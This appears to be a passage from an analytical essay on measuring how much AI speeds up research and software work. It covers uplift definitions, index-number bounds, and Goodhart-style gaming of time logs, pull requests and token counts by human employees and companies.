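Researchers have made similar guesses before. In March 2024, Forethought's five interviewees imagined a company with 30 digital copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power grew at its usual rate. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main limit. Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power of 0.55, would give a factor of about 42. The formula may work for the two- or threefold gains that people estimate now, but the interviewees evidently expected very large increases in labour to help less than it predicts.

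*How do top AI labs vet architecture/algorithm changes?* quotes another guess, from Sholto Douglas, a researcher on Google's Gemini models, that ten times as much computing power would make the Gemini programme about five times as fast. This implies an exponent of 0.7 for computing power, since 10^0.7 is about 5. If the two exponents add up to 1, as in Greenblatt's formula, the exponent for labour is 0.3, the bottom of the range Greenblatt finds plausible.

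The limit varies between kinds of research. Forethought's interviewees said coding time usually limits small experiments, so faster coding would let people run many more of them. They were less sure that many small experiments could replace a large one, because some methods work only at large scale. They also expected AI to get more out of the same computers by designing better experiments and stopping hopeless ones early. Some thought this would help only a little, while others thought it could help enormously. A time log would record none of this gain if people spent the same number of hours on each experiment.

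### What changes when companies reorganise the work

The arguments about weak steps and bottlenecks assume that the job stays the same, but companies can change it. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist whose hospital starts using AI to read images. The hospital might create one job that combines supervising the AI with the rest of the radiologist's work, which is talking to other doctors, or it might give those two tasks to different specialists. Adding up the hours in the old job wouldn't show which arrangement is better.

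Reorganisation can save more time than Amdahl's law seems to allow. Suppose a researcher and an engineer each spend 30 hours a week on their own work and 10 hours coordinating with each other. If AI takes over the engineer's 30 hours, the pair's 80 hours fall to 50, a speed-up of 1.6. But the researcher could work directly with the AI, which would make the 20 hours of coordination unnecessary without automating any of it. Even if she needs 10 hours to direct the AI and check its work, the total is 40 hours and the speed-up is 2.

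The old boundaries between tasks matter even less when an agent completes a whole project. If it prepares the data, writes the code and returns a result, nobody has to decide where one task ends or hand the work over. Some tasks may disappear, such as writing memos that summarise key findings, which Epoch AI suggests AI systems might not need if they have other ways of communicating. Epoch AI also warns that AI could make progress by routes that don't resemble human research. In METR's 2025 check, the agent failed partly on documentation and formatting. METR thought it somewhat unlikely that such standards would matter less once AI maintains the code, since they are useful to anyone working on a large project.

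Bottlenecks may also be temporary. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers who studied code and releases expect better AI to help with the later stages as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks depend on each other, but that the share only people can do shrinks as AI improves. By Amdahl's law, reducing that share from 10% to 5% doubles the maximum speed-up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks needn't prevent runaway progress if automation advances quickly enough. It calls the evidence on computing power mixed, and the model in *Efficiency vs Capability* leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments slows research.

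This argument is a strong reply to anyone who treats today's bottleneck as permanent, but it is weaker as a description of current research. Agents at OpenAI finish fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, so people still have to divide most larger projects into pieces, check them and fit them together. A laboratory could measure how quickly that is changing by recording whole projects as well as tasks. For each research question, it would add up everyone's active time and the computing power used until its researchers accepted an answer, including failed attempts. Those totals would include the checking and coordination that task times leave out, and the laboratory could still compare them after changing which people or AI systems did each part.

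## Does past work still describe the job once AI is in use?

People tend to do more of whatever has become quick. A researcher who made two charts a week when each took her an hour may make twenty once an AI system can draw one in a few minutes. Her time sheets from before and after the change therefore describe different jobs, and AI appears to save much more time if you calculate the savings on twenty charts rather than two. Neither time sheet measures how much more useful her work has become.

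### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In May 2026, METR distinguished three meanings of "uplift". Old-task uplift is how many times faster people complete their pre-AI mix of tasks with AI. New-task uplift is how many times longer their current mix of tasks would take without AI. The current mix covers the whole working day, including tasks that don't involve AI. Value uplift is how many times more valuable a person's work becomes when they can change their mix of tasks.

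In METR's example, an engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests, and each document or pull request takes her an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She still splits her day evenly, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

With AI, the work that used to fill her 8-hour day would take 4 + 2 = 6 hours, so old-task uplift is 8/6, a gain of 33%. Without AI, the work that now fills her 8-hour day would take 4 + 8 = 12 hours, so new-task uplift is 12/8, a gain of 50%.

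Value uplift depends on what the documents and pull requests are worth together. METR assumes for illustration that a day's value is √(documents × pull requests), so she does best to split her time evenly both before and after she starts using AI. The day's value rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.66, a gain of 41%.

In a more extreme version, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. Her old day produced four documents and four fifths of a pull request, and her present day produces four of each. She could now do the old work in 4.8 hours instead of eight, a gain of 67%. The present work would have taken 24 hours by hand, which puts the gain at 200%, while value rises by 124%.

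The table gives METR's two cases as factors and extends the same formulas to larger speed-ups.

| Speed-up on pull requests | Old-task uplift | Value uplift | New-task uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 times | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 20 times | 1.90 | 4.47 | 10.5 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |

Old-task uplift cannot exceed 2 here, because documents took up half of the old day. At a hundredfold speed-up, someone using the old log would report that AI had made the engineer about twice as productive, while someone using the new log would report 50 times.

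### What this has to do with the cost of living

Economists ran into this problem long ago when they tried to measure inflation. People buy more of whatever gets cheaper, so no fixed basket of goods represents what they buy both before and after prices change. A Laspeyres index tracks the price of the basket people used to buy, and a Paasche index tracks the price of the basket they buy now. If we treat the hours a task takes as its price, old-task uplift is 1 divided by the Laspeyres index and new-task uplift is 1 divided by the Paasche index.

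In 1924 the economist A. A. Konüs worked out how such indices relate to the true cost of maintaining a standard of living. METR applies his result to working time:

old-task uplift ≤ value uplift ≤ new-task uplift

The engineer in the milder example shows why. With AI, she could repeat her old day in six hours and spend the other two on more of the same, to get a third more of everything. If she chooses a different mix of tasks, it must be worth at least as much to her, so value uplift is at least 1.33. Without AI, she could do two thirds of her present day's work in eight hours. She could have chosen that before AI and didn't, so her old day was worth at least two thirds as much to her as her present one. Value uplift is therefore at most 1.5.

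This argument assumes that a third more of everything is worth a third more. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the proof under that condition. If the engineer's team has little use for extra documents or pull requests, a third more of both might be worth only a tenth more, so the value of her day could rise by less than 33%. She could still match her old day's value in six hours or less.

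The argument also assumes that she knows how much AI helps with each task and divides her time accordingly. Suppose she thinks AI helps most with documents because drafts appear instantly, but checking them uses up all the time she saves. She switches to seven documents and two pull requests a day. This work would take nine hours by hand, so new-task uplift is only 1.13, below the old-task uplift of 1.33. The value of her day is √14 = 3.74, which is 6% lower than before she had AI, but anyone who trusted the ordering would have reported a gain of at least 33%.

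Mistakes like this are plausible, since developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. METR lists other reasons why the ordering could reverse. Someone may use a new tool for hours because she expects to get good at it, which makes her present mix look worse than her long-term choice. Employers find it hard to give people an incentive to maximise their productivity, and there is no standard way to divide a day into tasks.

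### One day, two uplifts

METR's transcript study describes a researcher who spends four hours coding at four times her normal speed and four hours in meetings. Her eight-hour day covers work that would otherwise take 20 hours, so her speedup for the whole day is a factor of 2.5.

That is correct if the four hours of coding are what she does now. But if they come from a time sheet she filled in before she had AI, that coding would now take one hour. Her meetings would still take four, so she could finish her old day in five hours, a factor of 1.6.

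The 2.5 figure is a new-task uplift, and calculating it requires a record of how she spends her time now, such as session transcripts together with a calendar. The 1.6 figure is an old-task uplift, and calculating it requires a log from before she used AI. A report that coding is "half the job" and AI makes it "four times as fast" could mean either uplift unless it gives the date of the log.

Value uplift depends on the elasticity of substitution between code and her other work. Cunningham's formulas for the two readings give the following value uplifts for a fourfold speed-up.

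| Elasticity | Coding was half her time before AI | Coding is half her time now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.92 | 1.37 |

As coding becomes a better substitute for other work, the gain from faster coding rises in one column and falls in the other. When coding is a good substitute, a researcher who gets faster at it spends more of her hours on it. She gains a lot if she was already coding for half her time before AI. But if coding reached half her time only after this shift, it must have been a small part of her job before, and the speed-up gained her less.

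A laboratory with time logs from before and after it adopted AI can estimate the elasticity instead of guessing it. If coding became four times as fast and rose from 50% to 80% of a researcher's time, the ratio of coding time to other time went from 1 to 4, which implies an elasticity of 2 and a value uplift of 2.5. If coding instead fell to 20% of her time with the same speedup, the elasticity is 0 and the value uplift is 1.6. This is probably the best use of an old time sheet, but it assumes that the elasticity stays the same as coding gets faster, which is clearly false for some kinds of work.

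### Work people do only because it is cheap

Cunningham explains the difficulty by imagining an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Most people spend almost nothing on gold, so judged by what they used to buy, they gain almost nothing. Once gold is cheap, however, they might buy many things made of it. If they end up spending 1% of their income on gold, everything they now buy would have taken about twice their income at the old gold price, so they appear to be twice as rich. Their actual gain is much closer to zero, because the gold mostly replaces steel and bronze that worked well enough. Nobody could have predicted how much gold people would buy by studying small changes in the old price, because people would have bought hardly any at prices close to it.

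The "Cadillac tasks" in METR's transcripts are the equivalent in office work. Cunningham compares them to a Cadillac whose price suddenly falls to that of a Toyota while other cars' prices stay the same. In Cunningham and Whitfill's example, one of them began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Earlier tools had made apps easier to build too, but not enough for him to bother. Months of work now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain. But he had built almost no apps before, which is evidence that they weren't worth much to him relative to the work they used to take.

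Cunningham and Whitfill measure the gain from a faster task by the area under a demand curve, which shows how many times a person would do the task depending on how many hours it takes. Say a dashboard takes a researcher 16 hours by hand and one hour with AI. She would spend up to three hours on her first dashboard, up to two on a second and less than one on a third, so she built none by hand and now builds two. She would have spent up to five hours on those two and spends only two, so she gains three. An estimate from her old log would put the gain at zero because it contains no dashboards, while one from her new log would put it at 30 hours because it contains two that each seem to have saved 15.

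Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that this may partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth has remained modest. But it can't explain why developers were slower with AI than without it in METR's first trial, where they worked on tasks they wanted to do anyway.

In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic (2025), respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise. Their examples included interactive dashboards, tedious but useful documentation and tests, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. Anthropic also classified Claude Code transcripts from the same period and found that 8.6% of tasks were small fixes to everyday annoyances, which staff said they would usually have put off.

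The 27% is a rough estimate. It comes from Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, which offered five answers, from "0-20%" to "80-100%". Anthropic presumably averaged the midpoints of these bands. A true answer can be up to ten points from its midpoint, so the true average could be anywhere from 17% to 37% even if everyone picked the right band. The question also doesn't specify whether to measure work by the hours spent with Claude or the hours it would have taken by hand. Respondents had to give their names. The survey dates from August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was the company's best model. Agents are now far more capable, so the share is probably higher.

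The same people said they used Claude in 59% of their work. Multiplying the averages suggests that about 16% of their total work consisted of tasks nobody would have done before AI, so earlier logs would not include them.

Some of that work could still be valuable. If a researcher skipped a task that would have taken two weeks, it was worth less to her than two weeks of other work, but it could still have been worth one. Anthropic's pre-training team, which carries out the first and largest stage of training, used Claude Code mostly to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments. One of those experiments could turn out to matter more than anything in the team's old log. In other cases, it is hard to define how long the work would have taken without AI. An engineer who normally worked on servers built a complex user interface with Claude and said he couldn't have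 done it himself, at least not in time. Any estimate of his time without AI would have to include learning a different speciality.

### Old hours and new speed-ups

Many estimates, including Anthropic's for the US economy, combine hours from old logs with speed-ups from present use of AI. According to METR, people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of the economy's work, weighted by wages, and by Claude's estimate it makes those tasks five times as fast. Multiplying 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5 gives a gain of a little over 17%. Spread over ten years, this is the 1.8% a year that Anthropic reported.

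METR thinks the result is probably too high, even though using time shares from old tasks might be expected to make it too low. Each entry in the government's list of tasks covers many different tasks. The conversations with Claude may come from the tasks AI helps with most, and people may have started doing those tasks only because AI made them quick.

Suppose a translator used to spend ten hours a week on contracts, which she must check line by line however she produces the first draft. With Claude, she also starts translating short emails, five times as fast as by hand. She still translates for ten hours a week, but now spends eight on contracts and two on emails, and every conversation with Claude shows a fivefold speed-up. Anthropic's method would apply that speed-up to all ten of her old hours, even though her old contracts would take as long as before. METR concludes that if people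 shift their work enough within these groups, a very large speed-up in conversations is compatible with a tiny gain in value.

Anthropic acknowledges that its calculation treats Claude's estimates as reliable averages across all instances of each task, but it also counts unobserved tasks as having no gain, which lowers the total. Nobody has measured which error is larger. The problem METR describes is hard to avoid with categories as broad as "writing code". Anthropic's staff reported spending slightly less time on nearly every kind of task they used Claude for and producing considerably more. The hours recorded for a category like debugging could easily stay the same even if what people debug has changed.

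This makes the coding researcher's 1.6 less reliable, because it combined hours from an old log with a speed-up from present transcripts. If half of her old coding was difficult work on training code, where AI makes her only 1.5 times as fast, her old day would take 0.5 + 1.33 + 4 = 5.83 hours. Her old-task uplift would then be 1.37, so the 1.6 would be too high, even though it looked like a cautious lower bound.

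A laboratory could keep the mix of tasks fixed by drawing tickets at random from its old log and having people redo them with AI, provided that neither the people nor the agents can see the original fixes. METR's first trial came fairly close to this, since having AI didn't seem to change which tasks its developers did. In the second trial, up to half of the developers withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the mix matched neither their work before AI nor their work with it. METR's fixed research task avoids any change in the mix, so its 1.8-fold speed-up can't include anything people gain by choosing different work.

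### Asking people about value

None of these records measures value, so METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked them to estimate it. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked three questions about value: how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The medians were between 1.4 and 2.

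The reported speed gain was larger than the value gain, as one would expect if people were thinking of their present tasks when they answered the question about speed. METR was surprised that the gap wasn't wider. If an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and does everything else at the usual speed, the overall speed gain is 0.9 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9, even if nobody needed the website.

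The answers about value may still be too high. METR intended the question about fractions as another way of asking how long the work would have taken, but the two questions gave noticeably different results. For March 2025, respondents remembered a value gain of 1.3 times. That is close to the gain that developers in METR's trial believed they were getting at about that time, when AI was in fact slowing them down. Of the seven people who gave at least two answers of ten times or more, METR could inspect public work by two and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

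METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR thinks the most likely explanation is that they are correcting for an error they know about from the trial, but they may be overcorrecting, or AI may help less with their kind of work. The survey also didn't use a random sample. Many respondents came from METR's professional networks, and only about 2% of those it contacted by email took part. METR considers it plausible that the averages are accurate but suspects that respondents would give lower numbers if they thought about the questions for longer.

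The median respondent also claimed they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. That seems consistent with a large gain, but METR gives it little weight, partly because employers get most of the benefit of an employee's extra output. METR suggests asking managers about value instead, and taking AI away from some respondents for a month to test what they say they would pay.

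METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys also think of their present tasks. In the poll where research staff reported producing four times as much, Anthropic asked about projects they would have done anyway. This wording excludes projects that exist only because of AI, but respondents could still count twenty extra charts in a project that would otherwise have had two.

### What a log from before AI can bound

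An old log can give a lower bound on value uplift if someone measures how much AI speeds up the work recorded in it, and if people choose their present work sensibly. For the researcher who used to code for half her day, the lower bound is 1.6 if the fourfold speed-up holds for her old code. The upper bound, by Cunningham's formulas, is 4, which she would reach only if code could replace everything else she did. The old log alone can't narrow the range between 1.6 and 4.

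An old log doesn't record the work that AI has created, such as writing instructions for agents and checking what they produce. Researchers have to count those hours as part of the time the old tasks take with AI, or their lower bound on AI's benefit will be too high. The log also can't put an upper bound on the value of work that was impossible before.

The range widens with a longer wait between measurements, as in the example of the engineer's pull requests. Economists handle the same problem in price indices by updating the basket regularly and multiplying the changes together. A laboratory could do this by logging its work again each time it adopts a better model. Suppose that coding becomes four times as fast in two steps, doubling each time, and that researchers spend half their time on it throughout. Comparing only the beginning and end gives an old-task uplift of 1.6 and a new-task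 uplift of 2.5. With another log in between, each step gives 1.33 and 1.5, and multiplying the steps gives 1.78 and 2.25. The range shrinks by almost half, although errors in measuring the speed-up at each step also multiply.

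## Do records stay accurate once people are judged by them?

When a laboratory logs its work again with every new model, its staff have time to learn what the log is for. If they think it will affect their pay, budget or jobs, they may change how they work or what they record, and the log will then change for reasons unrelated to AI. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments rely on them for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, doesn't explain how this happens.

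### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, three of which can operate even when everyone is honest.

The simplest problem is choosing the best result on a noisy measure. Suppose a company's teams save an average of 10 hours a week with AI, and it publicises the team with the highest logged saving, 20 hours. That team probably did save more than most, but its log probably also contains errors in its favour. If true savings and errors vary by the same amount and both follow bell curves, the best guess for the team's true saving is 15 hours. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking basketball players by height alone, and notes that it seems the easiest of the four problems to fix, since a statistician can adjust the figure towards the average. That adjustment requires knowing how large the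 errors usually are.

The problem is worse if a few errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, the very highest measurements tend to have lower true values than those just below them. Work logs contain extreme errors, such as the SiP task that a developer used as a catch-all for many small jobs. A company that tested agents on the longest tickets in its log could end up with many tickets like that.

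A measure can also fail outside the range in which people tested it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Lines of code may have a similar limit. When people typed all their code by hand, more lines usually meant more work. An engineer who merges eight times as much code as in 2024 is far outside that range, so the relationship may not hold for her.

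Managers can reduce recorded task times without speeding up the work. For example, if a manager tells staff to open tickets only when they are ready to start work, the average time from opening to closing will fall.

Finally, people can game a measure on purpose. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. Gaming is especially hard to correct because the errors all go in the same direction. Logging more tasks averages out random mistakes but doesn't help if everyone is exaggerating.

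### Rewarding the part that is easy to count

A log can mislead even when every entry is accurate. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some parts of the work. They showed that if the parts compete for a worker's time and attention, paying more for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. If the rest matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed salary.

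Suppose a researcher divides a 40-hour week between coding, which her company logs, and deciding what to test, which it doesn't. The value of her week is √(coding hours × deciding hours), so she does best with 20 hours of each, for a value of 20. The company then introduces a bonus for coding, and each hour's bonus matters as much to her as 0.75 units of value. If she codes for c hours, she now wants to maximise

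√(c × (40 − c)) + 0.75c

which is highest when c is 32. Her logged coding rises by 60%, while the value of her week falls by 20%, to √(32 × 8) = 16.

People may also work longer to earn a bonus, which the example leaves out. But with this mix of coding and deciding, she would have to work 50 hours to produce what she used to produce in 40.

A bonus for coding would also violate Kwa's assumption that people write code only when it is the best use of their time. People would write code even when other work was more valuable, which would raise the uplift estimated from merged code while lowering the value of their work.

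### What people can do to each record

When a time sheet has to add up to a full day, it is hard to invent hours but easy to charge them to the wrong task. Suppose a team spends 20 hours on maintenance and 20 on new features, but charges five of the maintenance hours to features because its maintenance budget is nearly used up. An agent that could do all the maintenance and none of the feature work could do half the team's work, but its share calculated from the log would be 15 hours out of 40, or 37.5%. Rounding can also hide savings. If a firm rounds each job up to a whole hour for billing, a job that AI shortens from 50 minutes to 10 will be recorded as an hour both before and after.

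Developers whose managers judge them on meeting their estimates have a reason to pad those estimates. Padding inflates the measured time savings from AI if a researcher uses the estimate as the time a task would have taken without it. For example, if a four-hour job has an estimate of six hours and takes two hours with AI, the time savings factor comes out as 3 instead of 2.

Splitting a ticket makes a team look busier and can make an agent look better. With a 16-hour time horizon and the curve from the 560-hour example, an agent has a 44% chance of completing a 20-hour ticket. If the team splits the ticket into five four-hour tickets, the agent has an 80% chance on each, so adding up the hours would credit it with 80% of the work on average. If the five parts are useful only together, and the agent's successes on them are independent, its chance of finishing the job is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

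Story points are even easier to change, because a team assigns them itself. If it starts giving five points to jobs that used to get three, its output in points rises by two thirds with no extra work. A developer can also raise their commit count by saving one 400-line change as eight commits of 50 lines. Counting lines instead removes the incentive to split commits but rewards unnecessary code.

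### A company that set a target for pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for gaming of this kind at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the announcement.

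The researchers ran four checks for gaming, and all four gave evidence against it. Output rose by only about 10% at the time of the announcement, and most of the gain came after each developer started using AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had been splitting their work. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Developers also worked more days, but this explained at most a fifth of the gain.

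The evidence against splitting is good, but the evidence against padding is weaker, because AI tends to write more lines for the same job, which would also make pull requests larger. He et al. acknowledge that none of the checks measures how much the extra code accomplishes. Their main estimate of the gain from developers' own use of AI is a factor of 1.46, well below the 2.09 that the raw counts give. The rest of the increase came from company-wide changes, which could include better models but also any habits that everyone adopted because of the target.

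The goal covered merging code but not reviewing it. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while AI reviewers took over much of the checking. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of neglect. However, even without the goal, AI might have produced more code than people could review, and a study of one company can't separate the two explanations. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality.

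### Companies that ranked staff by AI use

In 2026 several large companies tracked how much AI their employees used, usually by counting tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes, and AI companies bill by the token. Roytburg (2026), in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*, describes a leaderboard on which a Meta employee ranked about 85,000 colleagues by the tokens they used. Together they used more than 60 trillion in 30 days. Workers began to call running up a high count "tokenmaxxing".

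Amazon managers wanted more than 80% of developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which cites the Financial Times. Employees told the newspaper that colleagues were running agents on unnecessary tasks to raise their counts. Some admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the company's leaderboard, one of them after managers complained about too little AI use. Amazon closed the leaderboard on May 29. The company told Lichtenberg (2026), for *'We may be flying blind'*, that the leaderboard was a trial version used by only some employees, and that it discourages measuring productivity by tokens.

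These accounts show that some people gamed the counts, but not how many did or what share of the tokens they wasted. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) call the reports anecdotal. They studied 404 engineers at JetBrains, a programming tools company that had set no target, and compared five weeks of the engineers' token use with their commits.

Even without a target, token use was a poor guide to output. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, she made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th. Most of the tokens were earlier text that the program resent to the model at every step, so keeping a long session open can raise the count without producing anything more.

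The study also shows why gaming is hard to detect from these records. Up to two fifths of the tokens didn't vary with the number of commits. Some of those tokens may have been wasted, but in 89% of the survey responses about coding agents, technical staff reported using the agents for something other than coding, such as research, planning or analysing data. An engineer who uses many tokens but makes few commits could be gaming the count or investigating a difficult problem.

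Dividing tokens by commits doesn't fix this. An engineer can halve her tokens per commit by splitting each commit in two. Honest engineers' scores also change with their workload. In a week with twice her usual commits, an engineer used about 40% fewer tokens per commit.

Changes in company policy have since partly reversed the pressure. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were capping employees' use of AI because of the cost. According to *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，"刷Token"行为被明确否定* (龙), Meta had included token use among hundreds of measures in its performance system. In September it told engineers that it wouldn't judge them by token counts. *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (KIberblick, 2026) quotes a spokesman who called this a clarification and said that Meta had always assessed people on their contributions, though some employees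 disagreed. Meta's token use over the year could therefore rise and fall with company policy even if AI's real contribution stayed the same.

### Old logs have older biases

Old logs have the advantage that nobody filling in a time sheet in 2015 was trying to influence an estimate of AI automation, but people had other reasons to misreport their hours. SiP's developers, for example, had to fill a seven-hour day. A contractor who bills by the hour gains from recording more hours, while an employee with a tight deadline may record fewer to avoid looking slow.

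If these biases stay the same, they mostly cancel when a researcher compares two periods, but not if the purpose of the log changes. Suppose a firm overstated its hours by 20% in 2022, when it billed clients for them, and records them accurately in 2026 because it now charges a fixed price. Its staff will appear to have become 1.2 times as fast even if AI hasn't sped them up at all.

Companies can also choose which old records to publish. An entry from 2015 may be exactly as the developer wrote it, but the company can leave out projects whose records would weaken its case.

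### Who wants a high figure and who wants a low one

Workers who expect AI to replace them have a reason to make it look less useful. They might log the time they spend checking an agent's work as time spent writing code, or describe a job as too unusual to hand over. Workers who could lose their jobs for not using AI have a reason to exaggerate how much it helps. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools (He et al.).

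AI companies face opposing pressures too. A high figure for how much AI speeds up research may impress investors and customers, while a low one can keep a company below a threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic has both incentives, since it sells Claude and ties safety commitments to a doubling in its rate of progress. These incentives are a reason to look at how the company chose its figures, though they don't prove that it skewed them in either direction.

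Companies that sell coding agents benefit from high estimates of how long their agents' work would take a person. *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) describes how Cognition estimates the working hours that each session with its agent, Devin, is worth. Cognition asked 126 users how long the work in 258 sessions would have taken them without Devin. Its model's first estimates were about half as long as the users' answers, so the company roughly doubled them. Cognition admits that users in its video interviews knew who was asking, which might have biased them. If their answers were too high, the scaling also inflated every later estimate.

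Cognition also made some cautious choices. It counts no hours for a session when none of the session's pull requests is merged, and the users' total is still 1.4 times its corrected total. But a customer deciding whether to renew a contract would be wise to have someone other than Cognition ask its own engineers.

### How well the safeguards work

The most obvious protection is to keep the measure out of decisions about pay, as Anthropic says it does with lines of code. Assuring employees of this may not be enough. Amazon told its employees that token counts wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times they worried that managers were watching the counts anyway.

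They had some reason to worry. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that Amazon published a memo in October in which it called token and line counts "deeply flawed" measures of productivity, but allowed managers to use them "with care and judgement" on the grounds that they correlate well with useful output. The weak relationship at JetBrains is evidence against relying on that correlation elsewhere. Amazon also described work that doesn't benefit from AI as "a finding, not a failing". If managers treat it that way, engineers will have less reason to exaggerate.

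A safer approach is to prevent managers from seeing individual records at all. In the JetBrains study, only one researcher could see the original records, and that researcher replaced people's names with codes before sharing them. The study's staff survey was also anonymous, while Anthropic's August 2025 survey asked for respondents' names. Anonymity protects individuals, but teams and companies still have an incentive to look productive.

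Random audits can deter false entries if tickets with more hours are more likely to be checked. In the 560-hour example, one of the 100 tickets accounts for 200 hours. An auditor who picks five tickets with equal probability has a 5% chance of including it. If she instead makes five random draws, each weighted by hours, the chance rises to 89%. She could then ask the engineer to explain the work and compare the explanation with commits, messages and calendar entries. This would expose a catch-all ticket, but a plausible exaggeration of an hour or two would probably go undetected.

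Screen recordings are better evidence of how long work took. In METR's first trial, the slowdown estimated from recordings was almost the same as the one estimated from the developers' own reports. Developers paid by the hour had some reason to exaggerate their times, but overstating every task by the same proportion wouldn't have changed the estimated slowdown. They also knew that METR could check the recordings, which may have kept them honest. Recordings can't show whether work was worth doing, since an agent doing a pointless task looks much like one doing a useful task. Employees who know their manager is watching may also spend less time thinking and more time typing.

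Another option is to use several measures that are hard to improve together. Microsoft does this with its EngThrive system (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026), which counts a gain in speed, ease of work or quality as an improvement only if the other two don't get worse. It also monitors developer satisfaction. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, pull requests per developer at Microsoft rose by more than 20%, but 78% of developers reported burnout, which pull request counts alone would not have shown.

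Houck and colleagues also try to choose measures that do some good even when people game them. For example, Microsoft tracks how soon new employees submit their first pull request. One part of the company gamed this measure by giving new employees trivial changes to make on their first day. Doing so still helped them, because they had to set up their computers and learn how the team reviews code. This evidence comes from Microsoft's internal data, and few measures of research would still be useful when gamed.

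Combining measures protects less against gaming when one action improves several of them. One of EngThrive's main quality measures is the number of pull requests per incident, such as a service failure. If a team splits every pull request in two, that ratio doubles. Agents make the problem worse because they can produce extra code, tests, documentation and commits at once. The most useful measures to add are those that gaming would push in the opposite direction, such as pull request size in He and colleagues' study.

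Letting outsiders examine a company's records is the main check on the company's incentives. METR had access to non-public material when it found the miscounted answer in the survey behind Anthropic's February report. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review, and prepared a second version of the review to cover the changes. This is good evidence that outsiders can catch errors the public couldn't see, but they usually depend on the company for their data. At the company with the pull request target, no employee took part in the analysis, but the researchers still had to trust the company's labels for which pull requests AI had written. The check would be stronger if reviewers could draw their own random sample of tickets and interview the people who did the work.
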